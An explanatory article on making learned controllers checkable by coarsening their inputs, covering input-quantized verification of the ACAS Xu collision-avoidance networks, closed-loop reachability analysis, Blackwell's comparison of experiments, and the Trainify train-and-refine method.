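# Coarse inputs for checkable AI: rounding, merging and naming what a learned system perceives

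## What coarsening an input means and why it helps checking

Coarsening an input means replacing it, before a system decides what to do, with one that can take fewer distinct values. For example, a temperature of 20.37 degrees becomes 20, or a camera image becomes a short description such as "pedestrian, left, near". Engineers coarsen signals to save memory and suppress noise, among other reasons. In systems that learn their behavior from data, coarsening also makes it easier to check what the system will do in every situation it can tell apart, because there are fewer of them.

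Without coarse inputs, learned systems are hard to check. A neural network turns its input into an output through long chains of additions, multiplications and simple nonlinear steps. Training sets the numbers in those chains (the parameters), so there is no designer who chose them and could explain them. Testing the network shows how it behaves only on the inputs tried, whereas verification means proving that a stated property holds in every case that some model of the system covers.

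Suppose a thermostat's switching rule is a trained network. A system's policy is the rule that chooses an action from what it perceives. This policy receives the temperature to the nearest degree between 0 and 40, so it has 41 possible inputs. Running the network on each input and recording "on" or "off" produces a 41-row table that completely describes the policy. To verify that the heater is off whenever the reading is 25 or more, one checks 16 rows, regardless of how many parameters the network has.

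The encoder is the part that turns 20.37 into 20. Here it is a rounding rule, but elsewhere it may be a neural network or a language model, and its output may be a list of concepts that people have named. A cell is the set of all detailed situations that the encoder maps to the same coarse input, so the cell of 20 holds every temperature from 19.5 up to, but not including, 20.5. The encoder must also handle temperatures outside the scale, such as −12 degrees. If it maps everything below the scale to 0 and everything above it to 40, the cell of 0 has no lower bound and the cell of 40 has no upper bound.

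### The scheme f(q(x))

Write x for the detailed situation, q for the encoder and f for the learned policy. The system's action is then f(q(x)). Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, used this scheme for small neural controllers, with the one requirement that q(x) always lies in a finite set S. For evenly spaced rounding with step s and offset b, the encoder is

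q(x) = round((x − b) / s) · s + b,

and the thermostat has s = 1 and b = 0. If two situations x and x′ share a cell, then q(x) = q(x′), and therefore f(q(x)) = f(q(x′)). The action is constant on each cell, whatever f is.

With coarse inputs, we can check a property of the form "whenever the situation satisfies P, the action satisfies R" by collecting the coarse inputs that situations satisfying P can produce, running f on each, and seeing whether R holds. This takes at most as many runs as S has members. The procedure is sound, meaning that it never passes a system that is unsafe in the model used. It also raises no false alarms. For example, if a rule requires the heater to be off from 24.3 degrees upward and row 24 is "on", the system does break the rule at 24.3, which rounds to 24. Changing row 24 to "off" fixes this, but it also turns the heater off at 23.6, where the rule doesn't require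 it.

Nobody has to analyze the inside of f. Jia and Rinard add that the runs can use the same software that will fly the aircraft or drive the car, so the small arithmetic errors that mislead other verification tools cannot make the deployed system differ from the one that was verified.

The alternative is to reason through the network layer by layer, which takes a lot of computation. A common type of neuron passes positive numbers on (active) and turns negative ones into zero (inactive), so 300 such neurons allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states. Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, and every known method for NP-complete problems can take exponential time in the worst case. Current tools compute bounds on the output for a whole region of inputs at once. If the bounds are too loose to settle the question,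 the tools split the problem and try again.

Tools for verifying neural networks have improved a great deal but still have serious limits. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) write that the task "remains an open problem". The largest network they scored had 138 million parameters, which is small compared with a modern language model. One benchmark covered vision transformers, which process images and are related to the networks behind language models. Its proposers had cut the networks down to between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. Another benchmark contained 60,000 questions about whether a slight change to a picture's pixels could alter the label given by one of six image classifiers trained for robustness. The contest's winning tool failed to answer 2,994 of them within 1,000 seconds each.

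Listing has its own weakness, because the number of input combinations multiplies with each added sensor. Five sensors with 41 readings each give about 116 million combinations, which take about two minutes to run at a million runs a second. Ten such sensors would take more than 400 years. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, therefore limit the approach to systems with few inputs, a group that includes many controllers. Rounding every pixel of a camera image would still leave far too many combinations, so the encoder has to coarsen the image much more drastically.

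(The literature often calls the rounding of inputs "quantization", and the same word also covers storing a network's internal numbers at low precision. That is a different operation, and it does not make verification easier. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) contains a proof that, for properties stated at the level of bits, verifying such low-precision networks is PSPACE-hard, which puts it in a class that most computer scientists believe to be harder still than NP-complete problems.)

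### Single decisions and whole runs

States in the same cell get the same action but can still evolve differently, because the physics acts on x and is unaffected by q. Rooms at 19.5 and 20.4 degrees both produce the reading 20, and both get heat. If ten minutes of heating adds 1.5 degrees, the first room ends at 21.0 and the second at 21.9, so one thermostat next reads 21 and the other 22.

An open-loop check tests whether a single decision is acceptable given its input. A closed-loop check examines the whole sequence of decisions and their effects on the world. A thermostat can pass the open-loop test "off at 25 or more" in every row and still let the room reach 27, because the radiator stays hot after the heater switches off. Bak and Tran make the same point about aircraft collision avoidance, where you can't tell much from a correct turn command until you work out how the aircraft responds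 and which command follows a second later.

Closed-loop safety is usually posed as a reachability question. *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Chen and Sankaranarayanan) defines this as asking whether a modeled system, starting from a given set of initial states, will ever reach a given set of unsafe ones. For systems that mix continuous motion with switching, the question can be undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it in every case. Even where methods exist, they quickly become impractical as systems grow. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) still calls scalability "the central obstacle" and reports that the best solvers do not yet handle the networks and nonlinear physics of real autonomous systems.

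Checkers therefore often settle for an over-approximation, a set that contains every state the system can reach and possibly some that it cannot. If no unsafe state lies in the larger set, none is reachable, and the check is sound. (It is sound for the model. If heating adds 2 degrees in the real room and 1.5 in the equations, the proof is about some other room.)

The thermostat example shows where the surplus comes from. Suppose the policy heats at every reading up to 22, and the checker tracks only cells. The next reading is 21 or 22 from 20, 22 or 23 from 21, and 23 or 24 from 22. Starting from 20, the checker's list after twenty minutes therefore holds 22, 23 and 24. But every room that began in the cell of 20 has warmed by exactly 3 degrees and is now between 22.5 and 23.5, so its thermostat reads 23, and the 22 and 24 on the list are surplus.

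Now suppose the property is that the reading stays below 24 for those twenty minutes. The checker will report the path 20, 22, 24 as a counterexample, a case in which the property fails. This counterexample is spurious, meaning that it exists only in the over-approximation. The rooms that go from 20 to 22 all arrive in the lower half of the cell of 22, while the rooms that go from 22 to 24 all start in the upper half. The error can be removed by refinement, which means splitting a cell because a check failed there. If the cell is split at 22.0, the half that is reachable from 20 leads only to 23.

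### Coarse for the system, or coarse for the checker

In that calculation, both the reading the policy acts on and the checker's record of the room were coarse. These are separate design choices that yield proofs about different systems, though writers call both "abstraction".

Coarsening what the system itself perceives changes the product. The proof covers f(q(x)), so it no longer applies if someone later removes q and connects f to the raw sensor, perhaps to get better results. Bak and Tran say explicitly that the original system may be unsafe even if the rounded one is safe. A failure in the rounded system might not occur in the original, so they replay each counterexample there to check.

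One can instead leave the system alone and coarsen only the model that the checker uses. Akinwande and colleagues do this for neural controllers that receive their exact inputs. They enclose the nonlinear physics between lower and upper bounds made of flat pieces, then propagate these bounds through the physics and the network over several time steps. The true motion always lies between the bounds, so the computed sets contain every real trajectory. Where the enclosure is too loose to prove the property, the algorithm splits it and bounds each piece again. A successful proof then holds for the controller as built, and the controller's performance is unchanged. However, the checker has to deal with spurious counterexamples and still has to reason through the inside of the network, work that listing avoids.

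A designer can combine the two by giving the policy a coarse input, so that its decisions fit in a table, and using an over-approximation only for the physics. Only the coarse input changes the system's behavior, so only it can reduce performance.

### What a coarser signal costs

Statisticians have long studied how much coarsening an input can worsen decisions. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, called one source of information more informative than another if, in every decision problem, any expected losses attainable with the second are also attainable with the first. He showed that this holds whenever the second source is a degraded copy of the first. Others proved the converse for sources with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell removed that restriction in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953). Börgers (2023), in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*, states the result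 in modern form. If matrices P and Q list the probability of each signal in each state of the world, P is more informative than Q exactly when PM = Q for some matrix M of probabilities. M randomly converts the first signal into the second, with probabilities that don't depend on the state.

An encoder is the simplest such scrambling, because each detailed input goes to one coarse input with certainty. For that case the proof is short. Value a signal as *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) does, by taking the best action for each observation and adding up the results, weighted by probability. Let w(a, x) be the probability of x times the expected result of action a there. Then

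When coarsening groups inputs x into cells c, choosing the best single a for each cell gives a total w(a, x) no greater than choosing the best a for each input separately: Σ over cells c of max over a of [ Σ over x in c of w(a, x) ] ≤ Σ over x of max over a of w(a, x).

On the left a single action has to serve the whole cell; on the right each x gets its own. Anyone who knows x can compute q(x) and act on that alone, so the detailed signal can never do worse. For a single decision-maker who uses information optimally, a coarser signal never raises the best attainable expected result. (The restriction to one decision-maker matters. In a game, opponents may react to what a player knows, and knowing more can hurt.)

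The two sides are equal when each cell has one action that is best for every input in it. That depends on where the borders lie as well as on how many cells there are. If the ideal thermostat switches at exactly 20.0 degrees, an encoder that rounds down to whole degrees loses nothing, while one that rounds to the nearest degree puts 19.6 and 20.4 together, so the thermostat must act wrongly at one of them. If the ideal switching point is 19.5 instead, rounding to the nearest degree loses nothing and rounding down does worse. Blackwell's order is partial, as *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026) notes. P ranks above Q only if every decision-maker prefers P, so neither of these encoders ranks above the other.

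Measured performance can still rise when the input gets coarser. This does not contradict Blackwell's theorem, which compares the best possible performance with each signal, because a particular learner with limited data may fall short of that best. With 1,000 recorded examples and 41 possible temperature readings, a learner has about 24 examples per reading. If the temperature is recorded to the hundredth of a degree, there are 4,001 possible readings, and most never occur in the data. A learner that treats each reading separately learns nothing about those. Neural networks generalize between neighboring inputs, so they gain less from rounding than this count suggests, but they can also fit chance patterns in fine detail. With enough data, the advantage of the coarser input should shrink, and the best possible performance with it still cannot exceed the best possible with the finer one.

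Expected results are averages, and safety often depends on rare cases that barely change an average. A thermostat whose scale stops at 40 degrees gives the same reading on a very hot afternoon and in a burning room. This does no harm if the thermostat controls only the heater, which should be off in both cases. But a fire alarm that relied on the same reading couldn't distinguish the fire from the hot afternoon. Checking a coarse design therefore means asking what the encoder discards and whether a safe decision ever depends on it.

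## Rounding a controller's inputs and testing every case

ACAS Xu, the version of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X for unmanned aircraft, issues turn commands when another aircraft (the intruder) comes near. Every second it picks one of five advisories: a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees a second), a strong left or right turn (3 degrees a second), or "clear of conflict", which means no turn. The choice depends on seven inputs: the distance to the intruder, its bearing, its heading relative to the aircraft's own, the speed of each aircraft, the seconds until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

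The original design used a lookup table, not a neural network. Its engineers modeled encounters as a decision problem with uncertain outcomes and solved it by dynamic programming, which computes the value of each action in a state from the values of the states that may follow. They stored the results in a table with millions of entries. The table took up two gigabytes, too much for practical flight hardware, so researchers trained 45 small networks to approximate it, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation. Each network takes the five geometric inputs and has 300 neurons, and all 45 fit into 2.4 megabytes.

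Replacing the table with neural networks made the controller small enough to use on an aircraft but harder to check. Anyone can look up an entry in a table, but a network also produces scores for all the situations between the table's grid points, where the table has no entries to compare them with. The Reluplex paper introduced ten safety properties for the networks, which developers of verification tools have used as a test ever since.

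### Running the network on every grid point

Jia and Rinard restored the table's grid without restoring the table. They put a rounding step in front of a trained network, so that it only ever receives inputs that lie on the grid. The grid has 32 distances, 41 bearings, 41 relative headings, and 4 speeds for each aircraft. The angles are 9 degrees apart, so an intruder at a bearing of 14 degrees appears to the network at 18. The distances are unevenly spaced, and the encoder picks the nearest one. For one network this gives

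32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672

possible inputs. Rounding leaves every grid point where it is, and the training data consist only of grid points, so training with the rounding step would be identical to training without it. A designer can therefore add the step to a finished network.

Jia and Rinard timed how long it took to verify the property that usually takes verifiers longest. It requires a strong left turn for a certain nearby intruder even if the previous advisory was "weak right". They compared listing every case on a single processor core with ReluVal, a 2018 verifier that ran on several cores. The small network had five hidden layers of 50 neurons, and the large one had seven layers of 100.

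| Method | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| ReluVal, one property | 0.622 s | 171.239 s |
| Listing 60 relevant grid points | 0.002 s | 0.002 s |
| Listing all 860,672 grid points | 0.384 s | 0.866 s |

ReluVal took 275 times as long on the large network as on the small one, while the full list took only about twice as long. The full list can also be used to check any other property of the same kind, because the outputs stay the same and only the comparison changes. The rounding step slows the controller by about 2%.

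The property covers bearings from −0.40 to −0.14 radians, and two of the grid's bearings, −0.314 and −0.157, lie in that range. But a true bearing of −0.40 rounds to −0.471, so a complete check has to include that grid bearing too. The figure of 60 seems to leave it out, because with three bearings, two own speeds and three intruder speeds, the count would have to be a multiple of 18. Leaving out such edge cells hardly affects the timing, but it makes the check unsound.

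The networks in this experiment were also stand-ins. For regulatory reasons, the developers of the original networks could not share their training data, so Jia and Rinard generated a table with modified open-source software and trained their own networks on it. Their large network recommended the same action as the table at 98.54% of the grid points and a different action at the other 12,600 or so.

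They did not simulate flights with the rounded networks. To argue that rounding does little harm, they cite earlier simulations in which the table gave effective advisories when the system used the nearest entry. This evidence is reasonable but indirect, and the rounding is not small. At a distance of 10,000 feet, a bearing error of 4.5 degrees places the intruder almost 800 feet to the side of its true position.

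### Is rounding still worth it for single decisions?

Verifiers have improved a great deal since that comparison. The contest that Ladner and colleagues describe still tests the ten ACAS Xu properties on the original networks, as 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds each. When the properties were new, some of these problems took days and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186, proving the property in 139 cases and finding a counterexample in 47. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, took less than three seconds on many of the problems.

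These tools check the network with its exact inputs, so the controller loses no precision. For single decisions by a network with five inputs and 300 neurons, speed is no longer a strong reason to round the inputs.

Exactness is still a reason to round the inputs and test every case. Three of the thirteen tools in the 2026 contest lost points on the ACAS Xu questions for wrong answers or missing counterexamples, though one of the three, an early prototype, accounted for most of the errors. The organizers also had to decide what counts as a counterexample when two programs compute slightly different outputs for the same network. If an input breaks the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found it gets its points, but the finding can't overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that cases very close to a boundary may still change category with the details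 of the computation. Listing the outputs of the program that will run on the aircraft removes this doubt.

Listing every case for the whole system would also take only about half a minute, at the speed Jia and Rinard measured for the large network. Their table distinguishes seven times to loss of vertical separation and five previous advisories, so replacing it would take 35 networks, one for each combination.

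### Rounding the weights instead

Engineers often round a network's weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs and intermediate results, to 8 bits or fewer so that it runs on cheap hardware. This other kind of quantization adds a rounding step after every layer, which a checker has to account for, and doesn't shorten the list of inputs. In *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić explain why many standard tools fail on such networks. An ordinary neuron's response consists of two straight pieces, which suits linear programming, but rounding turns it into a staircase with many steps.

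They checked whether small changes to the pixels could alter the answers of a 6-bit network with 52,650 parameters that recognizes handwritten digits. Their method settled all 99 test cases for the smallest changes and 56% of them for changes four times as large. Earlier methods had settled 1% at the larger size.

Rounding a neural network's weights need not make verification harder in theory. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, show that if the network's numbers have a fixed width, verification is NP-complete, just as it is for exact weights. This holds both for properties made of linear inequalities and for properties about individual bits. Verification becomes PSPACE-hard only when the property is about individual bits and the number width is part of the input, so that a few digits can specify an enormous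 width.

Every digital controller has a finite number of possible inputs, but five 32-bit numbers can take 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, more than 10⁴⁸, which is too many to test. Testing every case works for the rounded ACAS Xu because rounding its inputs leaves few enough combinations to run through. Rounding the weights would not reduce that number.

A property proved for a network with exact weights can fail once the weights are rounded, so the proof has to cover the version that will run. This is easy with rounded inputs, because one can round the weights first and then list the outputs of the finished low-precision program.

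### Working backward from collisions

These checks are all open-loop, so none shows that the aircraft will miss each other. Bak and Tran extended rounding to the closed loop, using the original 45 networks.

They rounded the physical state (relative position, heading and speeds) and computed the network's inputs from the rounded state. Motion is awkward to describe in distance and bearing, but in x and y coordinates, one second of flight under a known command is a linear step. That step can be reversed, so one can compute exactly which states lead to any given set of later states.

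Their search starts from the unsafe states, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and have no vertical separation. With a position step of 500 feet, a speed step of 100 feet per second and a heading step of 1.5 degrees, these states fall into

4 positions × 11 own speeds × 12 intruder speeds × 240 headings × 5 previous advisories × 2 kinds of vertical motion = 1,267,200

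partitions. (The vertical separation is either zero throughout or shrinking.) Starting from the collisions keeps this number down. A search forward from every possible encounter would have to cover a circle with a radius of 60,760 feet, which at the same step means tens of thousands of positions instead of four.

For each partition the algorithm does the following:

1. It takes the advisory that was in force during the last second and computes the states from which that advisory leads into the partition.
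2. It lists the rounded states that this earlier set touches and runs the networks on them.
3. It keeps only the parts of the set where a network really would have issued that advisory.
4. It repeats the procedure from those parts, one second further back.

A branch ends safely when no states remain. It ends in a counterexample when it reaches a state with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, because encounters begin at that range.

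Every counterexample is a real collision in the rounded system, but not necessarily in the original. Bak and Tran therefore replayed the encounter in the original system. If no collision occurred, they halved one of the rounding steps and searched again. They proved that this process ends either with a proof that some rounded version is safe or with a collision in the original system.

Testing found collisions, usually within a minute and at the coarsest setting. They also occurred when replayed in the original, unrounded system. In one case, the aircraft is flying at 140 feet per second and the intruder at 1,113. The system commands a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the aircraft is too slow to get out of the way. Another case is more troubling, because the aircraft is already leaving the intruder's path when the system turns it back. The two end up 254 feet apart, in a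 near-collision that would not have happened without the system.

Many of the failures involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran next restricted the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. They also halved the position and speed steps. This time the proof succeeded, covering 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes on a machine with 128 virtual processors. At 964 feet per second, just below that range, they found a collision in the original system. It looks avoidable, because the system keeps commanding a right turn for the last few seconds.

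Another counterexample may reveal a defect in how the network's inputs are encoded. The intruder is slow, at 390 feet per second, and the encounter lasts 159 seconds. Shortly before the end, the intruder crosses directly behind the aircraft, and its bearing jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. At that moment the advisory switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. Bak and Tran suspect that the jump causes the near-collision.

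### How rarely simulation finds these cases

Developers had tested the original networks with 1.5 million simulated encounters. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of the same size under their own assumptions, with random starting conditions. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch contained 17.07 near-collisions on average, or one in about 88,000 encounters. With the vertical separation shrinking, the average was 0.07, or one in about 21 million.

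The simulations also missed the more surprising failures. In 150 million runs, the aircraft's own speed never exceeded 343 feet per second in any near-collision with shrinking separation, so the results gave no sign of the failure at 964. In near-collisions at equal altitude, the slowest intruder flew at 928 feet per second, while the backward search found one at 390. A developer who looked only at the simulations might have concluded that the system fails only when a very slow aircraft meets a very fast one.

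### What the proof assumes and which system it covers

The model behind these results assumes ideal conditions. The intruder flies straight at a constant speed, and the aircraft also keeps a constant speed, follows each advisory exactly and immediately, and has error-free sensors. The collisions are convincing because neither noise nor a slow pilot could have caused them. The safety proof is weaker, though, because real intruders turn and real sensors are imprecise. Sensor error can also put a measured position in the cell next to the true one, so a proof that accounts for noise would have to allow for the advisories of both cells.

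The analysis can also miss collisions because it checks for them only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,200 feet per second each close the distance by 2,400 feet between checks, so they can cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone undetected. Bak and Tran note that known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

The proof applies to the rounded system, so the manufacturer has to install the same rounding in the aircraft, with positions rounded to 250 feet, speeds to 50 feet per second and headings to 1.5 degrees. Bak and Tran expect that rounding usually makes a controller slightly worse, but they did not measure by how much.

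### Leaving the controller unrounded

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, coarsened only the checker's model, dividing the state space into cells, and left the controller's inputs exact. They used a verifier to find every action the network might choose somewhere in a cell, then assumed that any of these actions could occur anywhere in it. From each cell, they computed where the system could go next and marked every cell that this region touched, which over-approximates the set of reachable states.

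They tried it on a textbook problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The state is only a position and a speed, yet the method needed 341,523 cells. ReluVal took 73 seconds to find the possible actions in all of them, and Reluplex took almost 16 hours. Running the network on 100 random points in each cell took 173 seconds and missed one action. ReluVal found 344,127 combinations of a cell and a possible action, so at most 2,604 cells, fewer than 1%, allowed more than one action. If the designers had rounded each state to a point in its cell, the controller's choice would have changed only within those cells, and 341,523 runs of a small network, one per cell, would have replaced the verifier.

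For collision avoidance, Bak and Tran compare their method with a related analysis by the same two researchers, which covered a simpler system with both speeds fixed and took 227 processor-hours for 74 million cells. With the same fixed speeds but larger networks, Bak and Tran's backward search took 60.6 seconds on 128 virtual processors, or about two processor-hours. However, the slower analysis applies to the unrounded controller and can allow for sensor errors, inexact turns and pilot delay, so the two results are not equivalent.

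Over-approximation can also fail to settle whether a system is safe. Akinwande and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Cai, Fan and Bak that divided a system's states into a grid of 100 by 100 cells. Cai and colleagues simulated 5,000 runs from each cell to find failures, then tried to prove the remaining cells safe by bounding the network and the physics together over up to three decisions. For a convolutional controller, a type of network common in image processing, 38.7% of the cells stayed undecided. Akinwande and colleagues try to resolve those cells with tighter bounds and with facts about the physics, such as the minimum speed that drag must remove at each step.

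Research on rounded and otherwise partitioned inputs continues for this reason. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) studies controllers defined on a finite partition of their inputs, which removes most of the work of bounding neurons over continuous regions during checking. Its method uses a failed closed-loop check to identify which of the controller's decisions to change, then changes them by locally patching a logic circuit that represents the controller exactly.

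### How the number of cases grows

Jia and Rinard's large network handled almost exactly a million cases a second. At that rate, a controller with 20 inputs and only 10 levels for each would need

10²⁰ cases ÷ 10⁶ cases per second = 10¹⁴ seconds,

or about three million years. A thousand such computers would still need three thousand years.

Finer rounding causes the same growth. Halving the step of all five ACAS Xu inputs makes the list 2⁵ = 32 times as long, which raises the time from 0.866 seconds to about 28. With 20 inputs, the list becomes about a million times as long. If a coarse controller performs badly, a designer can therefore switch to a finer grid only if there are few inputs.

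The list of cases can be shortened somewhat within that limit. Jia and Rinard suggest rounding strongly related inputs together, so that the list leaves out combinations that never occur. If two sensors measure the same temperature and never differ by more than one degree, 41 levels each, one degree apart, give 1,681 combinations, but only 121 of them can occur. The encoder then needs a rule for when a sensor breaks and the readings differ by more than that, since a safe response matters most then. One can also use small cells only where a decision depends on the detail, which is easier if the controller has learned on coarse states from the start.

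## Training on coarse states and splitting those where the proof fails

A designer can also coarsen the inputs before training. In reinforcement learning, a network tries actions in a simulator, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters toward actions that earn more reward. A network that sees only coarse states throughout training can learn to act as well as those states allow. The designer can start with large cells and split only those where the proof fails.

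A group in Shanghai developed this approach in two papers. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning on Abstract Domains*, trained controllers on fixed grids and checked them afterward. A year later, Jin, Tian and colleagues, in *Trainify*, moved the check into the training loop, which works like this:

1. Divide the state space into boxes. For a car on a track, a box is a range of positions combined with a range of speeds.
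2. Train the network. The simulator keeps track of the exact state, but the network receives only the bounds of the box around it, so a state of n numbers becomes 2n inputs. The chosen action then acts on the exact state.
3. Turn the boxes into a graph. The network picks a single action per box, so one can compute the range of states to which that action leads and draw an arrow to every box that this range touches.
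4. Give the graph to a model checker, a program that tests whether a property holds along every path through a finite graph.
5. If the property fails, split the boxes where it fails and return to step 2.

As with rounded controllers, the check needs only the network's output for each box. It is sound because the arrows over-approximate the real motion. It covers both claims that the car never does something and claims that it eventually gets somewhere.

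Unlike Bak and Tran, who kept the network fixed and replayed each counterexample, Jin and colleagues split boxes without checking whether the failure is real, because they cannot tell from a box which exact starting state led to it. Smaller boxes may remove the counterexample if it was spurious. Otherwise, retraining has to remove it. Retraining makes the result less predictable because it can change the action in any box, including boxes that caused no trouble before. The Trainify paper does not prove that the loop ends.

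### One step of the mountain car

The underpowered car from Julian and Kochenderfer's hill-climbing test has a position p and a speed v. With a push a, its next state is

next position = p + v

next speed = v + a − 0.0025 · cos(3p),

where the cosine term is the pull of gravity along the slope. Take the box with positions from 0 to 0.2 and speeds from 0 to 0.02, and suppose the network pushes right with a = 0.001.

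The next position lies between 0 + 0 = 0 and 0.2 + 0.02 = 0.22. Within the box, cos(3p) falls from 1 to 0.825, so gravity reduces the speed by between 0.0021 and 0.0025. The next speed therefore lies between 0 + 0.001 − 0.0025 = −0.0015 and 0.02 + 0.001 − 0.0021 = 0.0189. On a grid of equal boxes, these ranges overlap four boxes, two in position by two in speed.

The Trainify paper gives a speed range of −0.0035 to 0.0165 instead. Those numbers follow if the car pushes left and gravity is fixed at its value for position 0. The error is harmless here because both ranges touch the same four boxes. On a finer grid it would make the check unsound, since the car can reach speeds between 0.0165 and 0.0189 that the check would not cover.

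One of the four boxes is the car's starting box, so the graph contains a path on which the car stays there forever. The property "the car eventually reaches the hilltop" therefore fails. This counterexample is spurious because the real car can't stay in that box. Gravity outweighs the push by at least 0.00106 per step there, so the speed drops below zero within 19 steps.

Splitting the box should remove the loop, but this depends on the direction of the cut. To limit the number of boxes, Trainify cuts only along quantities that appear in the property. The hilltop property involves only position, so in the paper's example Trainify cuts this box at position 0.1. Both halves still lead back to themselves, and would even if the retrained car pushed left or not at all, because each half contains cars that barely move and cars that keep most of their speed, and the computed range combines the two.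 Further cuts in position don't help; removing the loop requires cuts in speed as well. The published runs did pass this property, so their grid was presumably finer in speed than the one in the example.

### What finer grids do for reward and for proofs

The 2021 experiments covered the mountain car, a pendulum that has to swing up and stay upright, a cart that balances a pole (the cart-pole), and a platoon of four cars that drive close together. Jin and colleagues trained each controller on a coarse, an intermediate and a fine grid. The mountain car and cart-pole controllers earned more reward on finer grids, while the grid made almost no difference for the pendulum. The platoon's reward fluctuated heavily because each collision brings a large penalty.

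The mountain car's positions run from −1.2 to 0.6 and its speeds from −0.07 to 0.07, so the coarse grid has 180 × 140 = 25,200 boxes and the fine one has 180,000 × 140,000, or about 25 billion. Coarse training eventually reached the same reward as ordinary training on exact states in all four tasks, but that comparison used the fine grids, on which the network receives the state almost exactly. It is therefore weak evidence that truly coarse inputs do not lower the reward.

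The checker needs to visit only the boxes it can reach from the starting states, not all 25 billion. It stopped after visiting 10 million.

| Task | Property | Boxes visited | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | angle stays within 90 degrees of upright | 1,100 | 2 s | proved |
| Pendulum | when the angle is zero or negative, the angular speed eventually stops being negative | 1,100 | 2 s | failed |
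| Mountain car | speed exceeds 0.02 near position 0.2 | 1.3 million | 19 min | proved |
| Mountain car | car reaches position 0.5 | 1.3 million | 19 min | proved |
| Cart-pole | cart and pole stay within limits | 10 million | 4.1 h | unfinished, no failure found |
| Four-car platoon | no collision | 10 million | 6.0 h | unfinished, no failure found |

The two unfinished checks are not proofs. The search works outward from the starting states, so it covered only the early part of each run, and a failure could lie just beyond the last box it visited. The finished checks apply only to a narrow range of starting states. The mountain car, for example, has to start at rest at a position between −0.5001 and −0.5.

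Jin and colleagues attribute the failed pendulum property to over-approximation. One box on the failing path leads both to a correct next box and to one where the angular speed is still negative, so the graph contains a path on which the pendulum never turns around. One surplus loop is enough to make a property with "eventually" fail. The 2021 algorithm, as printed, would also leave some loops out of the graph, because it draws an arrow only to boxes it has not seen before. If the program did the same, the proof that the car always arrives would be unsound. The 2022 algorithm draws every arrow.

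In an appendix, the group tested the cart-pole on four successively finer grids, with a new controller for each and a limit of a million boxes. The pole had to stay within 12 degrees of upright. The check failed on the first three grids and reached the limit on the finest. When the group relaxed the requirement to 12.6 degrees, the check on the second grid succeeded in 13 minutes after 510,000 boxes. The third grid, which divided the cart's speed more finely, needed only 350,000. A finer grid doesn't always require more boxes, because narrower ranges can spread into fewer cells.

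### Sixteen proofs out of sixteen

For Trainify, the group kept the mountain car, the pendulum and the cart-pole and added three standard control problems, B1, B2 and Tora. They tested one or two network sizes and one or two properties per task, and all 16 checks passed. For comparison, they trained networks of the same sizes in the ordinary way and ran Verisig 2.0 on them, a tool that bounds the motion of a system with a neural controller step by step. Verisig proved 8 of the 16.

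That comparison is uneven. Six of the eight missing proofs concern properties that Verisig does not support. The other two concern B2, where the system has to reach a target region. The ordinary networks violated this property 27 and 23 times in simulation, so no sound tool could have proved it for them. The ordinary cart-pole network also violated its property 12 times, while the Trainify networks had no violations. So the new method produced a better-behaved controller in three cases, and in the other five the difference lies in which properties Verisig supports.

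The method also produces a perfect score by design, because the loop stops only when the properties hold. The ordinary networks were not trained again after failing a check. The training times differ between two properties of the same task, which suggests that each property had its own training run. If so, no single mountain-car network was proved to satisfy both properties.

The evidence on checking speed is more convincing. When the mountain car's two hidden layers grew from 16 to 200 neurons each, Trainify's average checking time for the hilltop property rose from 26.8 to 29.1 seconds, while Verisig's rose from 45.5 to 3,709. Verisig can still be faster on small problems. It took 4.6 seconds for the smaller B1 network, while Trainify took 89 for one of the two properties. Trainify's cart-pole check took 54 minutes and covers only a limited number of time steps.

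Coarse training reduced reward little, if at all. In ten pairs of networks, the coarse one scored slightly higher in four, the same in four, and lower in the two B2 pairs (−29 against −26 and −27 against −24). The coarse networks were also less affected by moderate noise in the measured state, since a small error usually leaves the state in the same box.

All of this requires the equations of motion, which Jin and colleagues assume are available. They also assume that each action has exactly one outcome, and their networks always choose the same action in the same box. They say that plain boxes suit systems with few dimensions, and none of their six tasks has more than four state variables. They leave larger systems to future work.

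### Objections from a competing method

Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024), in *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework*, trained controllers with Trainify on the same six tasks and got worse results. The controllers for the pendulum, B1 and B2 satisfied the required property, but those for the mountain car, the cart-pole and Tora did not.

Their explanation is that splitting boxes gives the network finer inputs but doesn't discourage forbidden actions. Under one of their rules, a car moving right at high speed through the bottom of the valley must not push left. If training has produced a policy that pushes left there, smaller boxes don't change which action earns the most reward. On this account, refinement can fix a proof that fails because the boxes are too coarse, but it won't reliably correct a bad policy.

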